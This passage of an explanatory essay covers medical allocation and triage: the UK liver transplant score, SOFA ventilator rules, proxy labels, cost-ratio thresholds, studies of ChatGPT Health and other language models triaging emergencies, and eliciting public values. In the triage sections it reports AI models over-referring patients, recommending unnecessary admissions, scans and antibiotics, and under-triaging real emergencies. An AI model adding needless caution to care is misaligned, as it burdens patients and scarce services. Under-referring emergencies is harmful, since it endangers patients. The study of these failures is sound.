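The cap is easier to defend than it looks from the 30-year figure. The younger patient can wait three years, and another liver may arrive in that time, so she would probably lose much less than 30 years by missing this one. The older patient has only one year. Giving him the first liver and her the second could save both. But this works only if a second liver arrives, and under a lasting shortage it may go to someone whose need has become more urgent than hers. Persad and colleagues make the same objection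 to treating the sickest first.

The results since 2018 are mixed. Allocation shifted from younger patients to older ones, while death rates evened out across ages and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6 to 12 per cent under the scheme, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before it. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The switch from regional to national lists happened at the same time, so these before-and-after comparisons cannot show how much of any improvement came from the score.

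### The dispute over cancer, and what has changed

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) made the argument in the *Lancet*, in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. According to Narayanan and colleagues' account of the criticism, the waiting-list model expected a patient with liver cancer to live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during COVID-19, cancer patients rarely received a liver through the score. The developers had used separate models and data sources for the two groups, and the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other respects.

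*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023) is a reply in the *Lancet* by clinicians in Leeds and London who were not writing for NHS Blood and Transplant. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the reply argued that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Stable livers could explain why cancer patients as a group survive longer while waiting, but not why adding cancer to one patient's record should lengthen that patient's predicted life.

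In response, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022. Narayanan and colleagues describe this as correcting the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023, the organisation set the effect of already being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. Neither update changed the five-year limit.

A review committee went further in its draft report of September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, reports that the draft recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable in a revised scheme. The draft also called for an appeals process, a tool that lets people calculate scores, and a simpler score based on need, including quality of life if possible. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the committee had finished by the end of 2025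 and that the work was passing to an implementation team under Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the *Lancet* critics. In July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's page on the scheme still named the Transplant Benefit Score as its method for ranking patients.

Dropping age would fix only part of the problem. The waiting-list model uses age to predict that a younger patient can survive longer without a transplant, which lowers that patient's score. Without age, two patients with the same blood results would have closer scores, but the younger patient's score would still not count the years after the fifth. A score based only on need would not count those years either. That may be the right choice, but it would abandon one of the two results that NHS Blood and Transplant expected from the scheme.

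### Organ failure in place of the chance of survival

Pandemic plans for intensive care had a similar problem with SOFA, the organ-failure score that many protocols used to exclude patients. SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. Planners took a high total to mean that a patient would probably die even with a ventilator.

The total score did not reliably predict death. In the studies that Fiest and colleagues reviewed, hospital mortality among patients scoring above the common cut-off ranged from zero to more than half. Some of this spread must come from differences between the groups studied, but a fixed cut-off makes sense only if the same score corresponds to roughly the same risk in every group.

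Part of the weakness comes from how SOFA scores the lungs. Everyone competing for a ventilator has failing lungs, but the lungs contribute at most 4 of the 24 points, so these patients' ranking depends largely on their other organs. A patient dying of lung failure alone can score lower than one with several milder, more treatable problems.

SOFA may also err more for some groups than for others. It gives points for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. People with long-standing kidney disease already have high creatinine before a new infection, so they get points unrelated to it. In the sample that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 7 per cent of Black patients had kidney failure, compared with 3 per cent of white patients. A ventilator rule based on SOFA would therefore probably penalise Black patients more often for a chronic condition. Kidney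 disease does raise the risk of death, so some penalty could be accurate. A hospital could check whether the penalty is too large by comparing death rates among Black and white patients with the same score.

Even a perfect forecast of death does not show how much a ventilator would improve a patient's chance of survival. Suppose one patient has an 80 per cent chance of surviving with a ventilator and 60 per cent without, while another has 50 per cent with it and 5 per cent without. A protocol that favours the best prognosis would give the ventilator to the first patient, whose chance would rise by 20 percentage points, rather than to the second, whose chance would rise by 45.

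### Labels that copy past decisions

Designers can also train a model on clinicians' past decisions. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, call this the bottom-up approach and see advantages in it. The model treats identical patients identically, and nobody has to specify how to weigh urgency against survival, because the model infers the weights from earlier choices. Training on the decisions of many committees might also dilute the prejudices of any one of them, but any bias they share could become systematic. A hospital that wanted to change its policy would also have to add explicit rules, because its past decisions would not reflect the new policy. The 172 UK lay people in the paper's survey were split between training on past decisions and programming specific factors.

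The German study *Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0* (Bartenschlager, Grieger and colleagues, 2023) used a registry of 4,310 cases to build models that sort arriving COVID-19 patients into discharge, ward or intensive care. Its label was the care patients had received, so anyone who spent time in intensive or intermediate care during the stay counted as an intensive care patient. German physicians had not had to ration beds at that point, so the models learned where hospitals put people when there was room. Those placements are a poor guide to allocating the last free bed, since the physicians in São Paulo were far stricter with low-priority cases when only one bed was left.

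Bartenschlager and colleagues also tested a hypothetical fourth category, palliative care, and assigned it to every patient who had died. This labels someone who died after weeks of full treatment as a patient who should have gone to palliative care on arrival. A hospital that followed a model trained on these labels would withhold intensive care from similar patients, more of them would die, and their deaths would appear to confirm the prediction. In the study, adding the category did not improve the models' performance.

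Past decisions can distort a label even when it records a medical outcome. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk for complications. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model. If a hospital had relied on it, asthmatic patients would have lost the extra care that had protected them.

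### Why designers use proxies anyway

A hospital cannot wait for the ideal measurement. To measure 30-year survival after a transplant, NHS Blood and Transplant would have to study people who had their operations in the 1990s, and surgery and drugs have changed since. Five-year survival is available now, for patients whose treatment resembles today's. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise call the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable. Health has no single precise measure, while insurers record spending carefully and sicker patients cost more on average. An actuarial society had also used cost as its measure of accuracy when it compared ten leading algorithms.

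Some proxies are also hard to manipulate. A clinician who wants a liver for a patient can exaggerate the symptoms, but would find it much harder to alter a blood test. This counts against replacing a laboratory-based score with one based on quality of life, even though quality of life is closer to what patients care about. PSC Support, which wants quality of life included, agrees that this setting lacks validated tools for measuring it.

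A flawed proxy can also improve on what came before it. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the UK score saves more lives than the system it replaced, and do not want individual physicians to go back to making the choice without formal reasoning. These are good reasons to use a proxy, but they do not justify leaving its errors unmeasured. In both the US and UK cases, the organisations responsible could have measured those errors with data they already had.

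### Comparing labels on the same patients

A designer can examine a label before anyone's treatment depends on it, in four steps.

1. Write down the outcome that matters, in words, before looking at the data. For the care-management programme it might be "the improvement in health that extra support would bring". For livers, the sentence has to settle whether a year gained in the twentieth year after surgery counts as much as one gained in the first. If the scheme has two aims, such as saving years and preventing deaths on the list, it should state which prevails when they conflict.

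2. List the ways in which the label could differ from that outcome. Useful prompts are who would have a low value for reasons unrelated to need, when the counting stops, and which earlier decisions influenced the result. The first would have brought up patients with poor access to care in the US case, and the second is the objection that the patient group made in 2015.

3. Train models on several candidate labels and apply them to the same patients, whom the models have not seen before. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, did something close to this with the liver score. They simulated who would have received livers under the waiting-list model alone, the post-transplant model alone and the two combined. Overall accuracy won't settle the choice, because the labels in the US experiment performed about equally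 well on most measures and still selected very different people.

4. Look at who moves up and who moves down. Totals can hide this, since two labels may save the same number of lives and save different people. The designer should break down the changes by age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis, and then read individual records near the cut-off. It also helps to change one fact about a patient and see what happens to the score. Adding cancer to a record would have exposed the fault in the UK's waiting-list model.

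People outside the design team can do some of this checking if they have the means. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, discovered how the liver score treated younger people by using a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. Health officials had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the score. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of patient charities asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for it to be published in a form that patients could follow.

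The comparison is hardest where nobody can observe the outcome that matters, as with survival over 30 years. Designers can then vary their assumptions, such as the time horizon, and see whether the order of patients changes. The order of our two liver patients changes at seven years, so the choice of horizon affects which of them ranks higher. Someone with authority over the scheme therefore has to choose the horizon and give a reason for it. The length of the available follow-up data is not a sufficient reason.

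## Setting the relative cost of missed emergencies and false alarms

A hospital that predicts the right outcome must still decide how to act on the prediction. Suppose its triage software estimates that a woman has a 12 per cent chance of needing emergency care now. Telling her to stay at home carries a 12 per cent chance of missing an emergency, while telling her to come in carries an 88 per cent chance of wasting her evening and a place in the emergency department. The right advice depends on the cost ratio between these two mistakes, written r here.

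### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Give an unnecessary referral a cost of 1, a missed emergency a cost of r, and a correct decision a cost of 0. For a patient whose probability of an emergency is p:

expected cost of staying at home = r × p

expected cost of referral = 1 × (1 − p)

Referral has the lower expected cost when rp > 1 − p. Collecting the terms in p gives (1 + r)p > 1, so the rule is:

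refer when p > 1 / (1 + r)

| r | Threshold | Cost of keeping her at home | Cost of referring her | Advice at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.12 | 0.88 | Stay at home |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.60 | 0.88 | Stay at home |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.20 | 0.88 | Come in |

For this patient the advice changes at a ratio of about 7.3.

A hospital that sets r at 10 is just willing to bring in ten people needlessly to catch one more emergency. Its threshold is a risk of 9.1 per cent, and among eleven patients at that risk we should expect one emergency and ten false alarms. Across everyone the hospital refers, the proportion of false alarms will usually be much lower, because most of those patients are at higher risk.

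A very high ratio can be unsafe. At r = 100 the service would refer anyone with a risk above 1 per cent, so other patients would wait longer. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* points out that over-triage takes scarce resources away from sicker patients and can worsen crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes.

A threshold also determines the service's sensitivity, which is the share of true emergencies that it refers, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of all other patients that it refers. A lower threshold tends to raise both. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so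 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The cost ratio determines which point on the curve to use, and better software raises the whole curve.

### ChatGPT Health and 64 emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, a friend's remark about how serious the problem was, and obstacles to care such as poor insurance, producing 960 responses. For each patient the service had to pick one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to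 an emergency department now.

Three physicians judged that 64 of the responses concerned patients who clearly needed an emergency department. In 33 of those responses (51.6 per cent), the service told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of 128 people who could have stayed at home, it told 83 to get medical attention, which looks overcautious, but it sent none to an emergency department. Yamin and colleagues counted only needless referrals to an emergency department as false alarms, and put the service's false-alarm rate at about 10 per cent.

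A record like this has at least two possible explanations. The software may not have recognised the emergencies, in which case it needs better medical knowledge. Or it may have recognised the danger but referred people only when the probability of an emergency was high, in which case somebody needs to give it a different cost ratio. Ramaswamy and colleagues found hints of both in the service's written explanations. For an asthma patient, the explanation listed raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. For a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the service called the case "mild" and advised care outside hospital, apparently confusing the condition with ordinary high blood sugar. The asthma case looks like a high threshold and the diabetic case like a gap in knowledge,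 although a model's explanations are weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

### Recovering the ratio from behaviour

Yamin and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by experiment. They gave the same case descriptions to GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, and to five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They ran each model at three reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering, for a total of 18 configurations.

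For each case, they asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In a separate conversation, they asked it to answer yes or no to whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. Keeping the questions apart prevented the model from adjusting its probability to suit a decision it had already given.

The two sets of answers together reveal an implicit cost ratio. Suppose a model refers patients when it estimates a 20 or 30 per cent chance of an emergency and sends them home when it estimates 5 or 10 per cent. Its threshold lies between 10 and 20 per cent, so its ratio lies between 4 and 9. The decisions alone would not be enough, because a model that sends home a patient in danger may have either accepted a large risk or underestimated it.

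Real decisions don't switch cleanly at one probability. The researchers therefore fitted a curve, using a method from an earlier paper by several of them, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). With only two options, the method amounts to:

chance of referral = 1 / (1 + e^−[mp − f(1 − p)])

Here m is the apparent cost of a missed emergency in the model's decisions, and f is the apparent cost of a false alarm. The expression in square brackets is the expected cost of staying at home minus the expected cost of referral. The two expected costs are equal at p = f/(m + f), the threshold from the formula above, where the chance of referral is 50 per cent. The fit finds the m and f that make the observed decisions most likely, and the ratio m/f is the implicit r.

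Yamin and colleagues used two sets of cases. The main set had 576 variants, and the 64 above were its only emergencies. The larger set had 1,248 variants, including textbook emergencies and the disputed cases that the main set left out, and they counted 640 of these variants as emergencies. They were able to recover the ratios from the larger set because this step compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities and doesn't require correct answers from physicians.

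On the main set, the models shown at high reasoning ranked patients very well, with areas under the curve between 0.95 and 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48 per cent of emergencies with about 10 per cent false alarms. With no ratio stated, the other models shown caught 94 to 100 per cent with 12 to 28 per cent false alarms. Their implicit ratios, recovered from the larger set, ranged from moderate to strong priority for safety, depending on the model and its setting. UCSF (2024) reported that two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, tended to recommend unnecessary admissions, scans and antibiotics when given doctors' notes from real emergency visits. Because the implicit ratio varies between models, a hospital that leaves it unstated could change its triage policy by installing an update.

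Asking the software for its ratio is less reliable than inferring the ratio from its decisions. In the earlier paper by Yamin and colleagues, which covered four diagnostic tasks, every model tested had difficulty describing the costs that best explained its decisions.

### What happened when the researchers stated a ratio

Yamin and colleagues next told the models how to weigh the two errors, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. With reasoning, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely across most of this range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded, however much the ratio changed. The two Claude models fell furthest short of the requested ratio at the extremes. Giving the models the probability threshold directly instead of a ratio produced much the same pattern.

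Weighting a missed emergency 5 or 10 times as heavily as a false alarm increased the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini with reasoning correctly referred by roughly 50 per cent, with no rise in unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against over-referral can explain much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage.

The experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that the instruction helped the model act on probabilities it had already estimated. Moving along an ROC curve normally means accepting more false alarms to catch more emergencies, so a gain with no extra false alarms suggests that the original decisions lay below the curve. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. At the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain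 the whole gap. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have applied any single consistent ratio.

The recovered defaults also don't fit well with the idea that the model is biased against referrals, since GPT-5-mini was among the configurations whose ratios favoured safety. One possible explanation is that a recovered ratio depends on the model's own probabilities. A model that refers everyone above 20 per cent has a ratio of 4, which favours safety, but it still sends home a patient with a true emergency if it puts the probability at 10 per cent. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's product settings changed the model's behaviour. Yamin and colleagues could not test this, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used was no longer available and OpenAI had not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. They therefore have good evidence that an explicit ratio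 improves GPT-5-mini's decisions, but only indirect evidence about what went wrong in ChatGPT Health.

### From written cases to patients

The 64 emergencies were 16 variants of each of four case descriptions, which covered two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. A referee objected in the journal's *Peer Review File* that variations which hardly changed the answers did not amount to 960 separate tests. In a supplementary test, ChatGPT Health missed none of 128 textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Adding these to the original 64 would raise its sensitivity from 48 to 83 per cent.

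However, the service leaned towards less urgent care on a wider range of cases. When physicians considered either an emergency department visit or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours acceptable, it chose the less urgent option 72.7 per cent of the time. This supports the high-threshold explanation better than the four emergency descriptions do.

The answer format also affects how often models appear to miss emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, though not ChatGPT Health itself, on the original case descriptions. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time with the original template. The rate was 50 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, and 21 per cent when the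 models answered the same messages with a single letter. All the misses in free text were advice to be seen the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. The effect was reversed in a separate experiment with the researchers' own asthma case, where three of five models always recommended emergency care in free text but mostly failed to do so when they had to pick a letter.

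Each format produced a new answer, so the design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a recovered ratio as a fixed property of a model. Yamin and colleagues asked for only a yes or no, so a hospital whose patients will read full paragraphs needs to recover the ratio from full paragraphs.

Clinicians also disagree about the standard. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients the service missed. A physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not accept that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. The original label has stronger support, since three physicians set it independently using published guidelines, but most of the headline failure rate depends on asthma.

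OpenAI objected to the whole test, and its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a service that fails with clear, complete information is unlikely to do better with the partial accounts patients give. This is plausible for a single message, but it doesn't answer OpenAI's point, because the service can ask for what the patient left out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60 per cent of free-text answers in their tests made emergency care conditional on something the patient still had to check or report. They call for tests with scripted replies to the model's questions, which they consider the most important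 experiment missing from this literature.

The right trade-off also depends on how common emergencies are among the patients. They made up 11 per cent of the main test set, and they may be much rarer among people who consult a chatbot. Consider a hypothetical system that catches 94 per cent of emergencies and has a false-alarm rate of 28 per cent, the least favourable combination of the ranges above. Compared with ChatGPT Health, it would add about 3 false alarms for each extra emergency it caught on the test set, but about 39 if only 1 patient in 100 had an emergency. At a cost ratio of 10, it would therefore be better than ChatGPT Health on the test set but worse for those patients. A hospital cannot assume that a sensitivity and false-alarm rate taken from a set of written cases are the right trade-off for its own patients.

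These tests also go out of date quickly. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used respiratory questions and found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. None of these figures comes from patients deciding what to do at home. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the physician calls performance in real-world triage the litmus test.

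### When the probabilities are wrong

The threshold formula assumes that the software is calibrated, meaning that of all the patients it puts at 12 per cent, about 12 in 100 have an emergency. Software can rank patients well without being calibrated. If it reported half of every patient's true risk, the order of patients and the ROC curve would stay the same, but a threshold taken from the formula would be in the wrong place. Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated.

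Suppose a hospital chooses a ratio of 5, which means a threshold of 16.7 per cent, but its software reports only half of each patient's true risk. A patient whose true risk is 20 per cent gets a score of 10 per cent and stays at home, although the hospital should refer her under the ratio it chose. To refer everyone whose true risk is above 16.7 per cent, the hospital has to set the software's threshold at 8.3 per cent, which corresponds to a ratio of 11 in the formula.

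The hospital now has a ratio of 5, which reflects its values, and a ratio of 11, which makes this software's decisions match those values. Yamin and colleagues call the first the target ratio and the second the best fixed utility ratio. They find the second by choosing the threshold that gives the lowest total cost on cases that clinicians have reviewed. This compensates for consistent errors in the probabilities, as long as the software still ranks patients well and the relation between stated and true risk stays stable. The hospital should record both ratios. Otherwise, someone may later mistake the 11 for the hospital's values and use it with better-calibrated software, which would then refer far more patients than the hospital intended.

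### When there are not enough places

Under the formula, the service refers every patient above the threshold, however many there are. Suppose the cost ratio is 10 and six patients contact the service on a night when the emergency department can take only three more. The net benefit of referring a patient is the expected cost of staying at home minus the expected cost of referral, which is 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1.

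| Probability of an emergency | Net benefit of referral | With enough places | With three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.40 | Refer | Refer |
| 25% | 1.75 | Refer | Refer |
| 15% | 0.65 | Refer | Refer |
| 12% | 0.32 | Refer | No place |
| 10% | 0.10 | Refer | No place |
| 5% | −0.45 | Stay at home | Stay at home |

With three places, the threshold becomes a cut-off in a ranking, and the cut-off falls between 12 and 15 per cent. It has the same effect as charging a price for each place, here anything between 0.32 and 0.65 of the cost of an unnecessary referral. If the price is k, the rule becomes:

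refer when p > (1 + k) / (1 + r)

Every referral takes up a place in the department, so the penalty for using a place applies even to true emergencies. The penalty falls to zero on a quiet night and rises as the department fills. A patient with a 12 per cent risk of an emergency may therefore get different advice on a quiet Tuesday and a busy Saturday, although nobody has changed their view of how bad a missed emergency is.

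When places are scarce and harms are equal, the cost ratio r no longer affects who gets in. The three patients with the highest probabilities have the highest net benefit at any ratio, so raising r from 10 to 50 would admit the same three. A hospital that wants to miss fewer emergencies on such nights has to create more places or improve its predictions. If the implied price stays high week after week, that is a reason to add staff.

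Scarcity also makes it harder to infer people's values from what they do. Someone who studied only the crowded night and ignored the shortage of places would estimate a ratio between 5.7 and 7.3 for a hospital that had chosen 10. The physicians in São Paulo, who were much stricter about the last free bed, may likewise have been responding to the shortage while their values stayed the same.

### When patients stand to lose different amounts

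A single ratio treats all missed emergencies as equally bad. Suppose one patient has a 12 per cent chance of a torn artery, and missing it would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Another has a 12 per cent chance of a condition that a doctor could treat the next morning with little harm from the delay, so missing it would be only 4 times as bad. A visit is justified above a risk of 4.8 per cent for the first patient and 20 per cent for the second, so the first should come in and the second can wait. A hospital could set separate ratios for a few groups of conditions, which would be more accurate than one ratio and still simple enough to publish.

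False alarms harm some patients more than others, which raises a harder question. For a patient who would lose a day's wages or face a large bill, an unnecessary visit might be twice as bad as for others. If a missed emergency still counts as 10, her threshold would rise from 9.1 to 16.7 per cent. At a risk of 12 per cent she would stay at home, while a richer patient with the same risk came in. Staying at home is in her interests as the formula defines them, but a hospital could reasonably refuse to let poverty reduce anyone's access to emergency care. It would do better to lower the cost of the visit. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, statements about insurance, transport or work had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

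Many services have other options besides referring a patient or sending her home, such as asking another question. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed emergency costs 10, and a question costs 0.5 whatever the patient's condition. Asking then has the lowest expected cost when the probability of an emergency is between 5 and 50 per cent. Below 5 per cent, the best option is to let the patient stay at home, and above 50 per cent it is to refer her immediately. The hospital therefore also has to set a cost for delay, which should be higher for conditions that worsen within hours.

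### How a hospital could set a ratio and check it

Hospitals and developers often say which error is worse without saying how much worse. The developers of a triage tool described by INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, write that they "accept increased utilization of precautionary checks" to avoid missing life-threatening conditions. This is consistent with treating a missed emergency as 3 times as bad as a false alarm, or 300 times as bad.

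To set the ratio, a hospital can ask how many needless visits it would accept to catch one more emergency. Choosing whom to ask and how to ask them requires separate methods. Whoever answers should see the consequences for their own hospital. For each candidate ratio, the hospital can run the software on past patients' records and show how many emergencies it would miss in a month, how many needless visits it would cause, and how much longer other people would wait. People who say 100 in the abstract may reconsider after seeing the effect on waiting times.

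Next, clinicians review a sample of local cases, and analysts find the threshold that best implements the chosen ratio. Yamin and colleagues think a modest sample would be enough. It should contain many different emergencies, though, since the hospital would learn little about strokes from 16 versions of one asthma case. Even if the software catches all of 50 independently chosen emergencies, its true miss rate could still be about 6 per cent.

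The hospital can state the ratio in the software's instructions or apply the threshold itself to the probabilities the software produces. Applying the threshold itself is usually safer, because some models respond weakly to instructions and a few hardly respond at all. Either way, the hospital should estimate the ratio from the final decisions and check that it matches the intended one. This check should use the wording and answer format that patients will see, and the hospital should repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

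Once the service is running, false alarms are easy to count because the emergency department examines everyone who comes in. Missed emergencies are much harder to find, because some of those patients recover, some go to another hospital and some die at home. If the hospital relies on its own records, it will see nearly all the false alarms but only some of the misses, and its staff may push for a higher threshold as a result. It can correct for this by following up a few days later with a random sample of the people it told to stay at home, drawn more heavily from those who fell just below the threshold.

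## Asking people for their values

A hospital that wants a cost ratio for its triage software could ask people for the number directly, show them two triage policies and ask which is better, or bring them together to argue about it. These are all forms of elicitation, which means any procedure for finding out what people value, and they can produce different answers from the same person. Much of the detailed evidence comes from studies in which people choose between two kidney patients.

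### How choices become weights

In a pairwise choice, the respondent sees two patients and says which one should get the kidney. Researchers often analyse the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a score s and assumes that:

chance of choosing A over B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If v is the logarithm of the score, the same model becomes a logit:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = v_A − v_B

If people choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, the difference in value is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If they choose B over C 60 per cent of the time, that difference is about 0.41. The differences add up, so A is worth 1.79 more than C, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C 86 per cent of the time. If they do so only 65 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits all three results, and the fitted scores are a compromise.

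To find out how much each feature counts, researchers write a patient's value as a weighted sum, such as 0.1 for each year of life gained plus 0.5 for each dependent. One dependent then counts as much as five years. A patient who would gain 20 years and has no dependents has a value of 2.0, and one who would gain 10 years and has one dependent has a value of 1.5. The model predicts that people would choose the first patient 62 per cent of the time.

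A discrete-choice experiment uses the same mathematics, but the researcher plans the combinations of features so that the weight of each can be estimated separately. Our hospital could use this method to find its cost ratio by asking respondents to choose between policies that differ in missed emergencies and needless visits per month. If the fitted weights were −0.40 for each missed emergency and −0.04 for each needless visit, the ratio would be 10.

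A difference of 1.39 measures how reliably people choose A, not how much more they think A's survival matters. If everyone thought A had a slightly better claim, nearly everyone would choose A, and the estimated difference would be huge. To learn how strongly people feel, researchers need choices in which the features conflict, such as more years of life for one patient and more dependents for the other. The ratio between two weights is also safer to use than their size, because a respondent who answers erratically gets smaller weights on everything.

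### Other ways of asking

| Method | What the respondent does | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each feature, say from 1 to 7 | An average score per feature | People use the scale alike, and its steps are equal |
| Dividing points | Splits 100 points among features | A share per feature | People have the same range in mind for each feature |
| Ranking | Puts several patients or features in order | An order, or an average rank | People can compare the whole list at once |
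| Best-worst scaling | Picks the most and least important item from each of several short lists | Times picked as best minus times picked as worst, divided by times shown | Both picks reflect the same scale of importance |
| Interview | Chooses and explains why | Rules and reasons, with rough weights at most | The explanation describes how the person really decided |
| Deliberation | Hears evidence and other views, then answers again | A revised choice, rating or recommendation | Discussion improves answers and doesn't just favour confident speakers |

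Ratings and rankings are quick to collect, but they rarely show how people would trade one feature against another. Someone who rates life expectancy at 6 and dependents at 4 has not said how many years of life should count as much as one dependent. Best-worst scaling forces people to distinguish between features they might all rate as important. However, one item on every list has to come last, so a low score doesn't mean that people think the item is irrelevant.

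### Deciding which features may count

A pairwise study estimates a weight for every feature it shows, including features that respondents think should play no part. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, one participant said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then found himself considering them when he compared two patients. Researchers should therefore ask which features are acceptable before they ask anyone to choose between patients.

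*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used an open question to ask 100 people recruited online for four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had given it as an example. Health problems related to behaviour, such as drug use, had 53 mentions in favour and 5 against, and other health problems had 44 and 9. Criminal record had 9 in favour and 4 against, but the researchers caution that more people, perhaps 30, might have accepted it if the survey had asked about it directly.

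The UK liver survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked people directly, having them rate 13 factors on seven-point scales. Most would give priority to younger patients, those likely to take their medication, and those with greater urgency, a better chance of survival, more years to gain, a better quality of life or lower alcohol use. Most considered past crime, future crime, contribution to society, social disadvantage and gender irrelevant. Half the respondents were told that a transplant committee would use the factors and half that an AI would, which made very little difference.

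In the same survey, 69.2 per cent of respondents found it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers, and 87.2 per cent wanted a transplant committee to be able to override it. When respondents divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, accuracy received the most, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. About one in ten said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used, which would be a serious loss if they acted on it. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues describe the answers as relatively intuitive, and they leave open how to trade off the accepted factors. A designer using their list would know to count both urgency and survival, but not what to do with a very urgent patient who will probably die even with a transplant.

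### Lay choices in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues went on to measure trade-offs in kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

The researchers combined age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission) into eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 people each chose one profile from every one of the 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 choices. The researchers then used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into scores, with the most popular profile set at 1.

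| Age | Drinking | Other health problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

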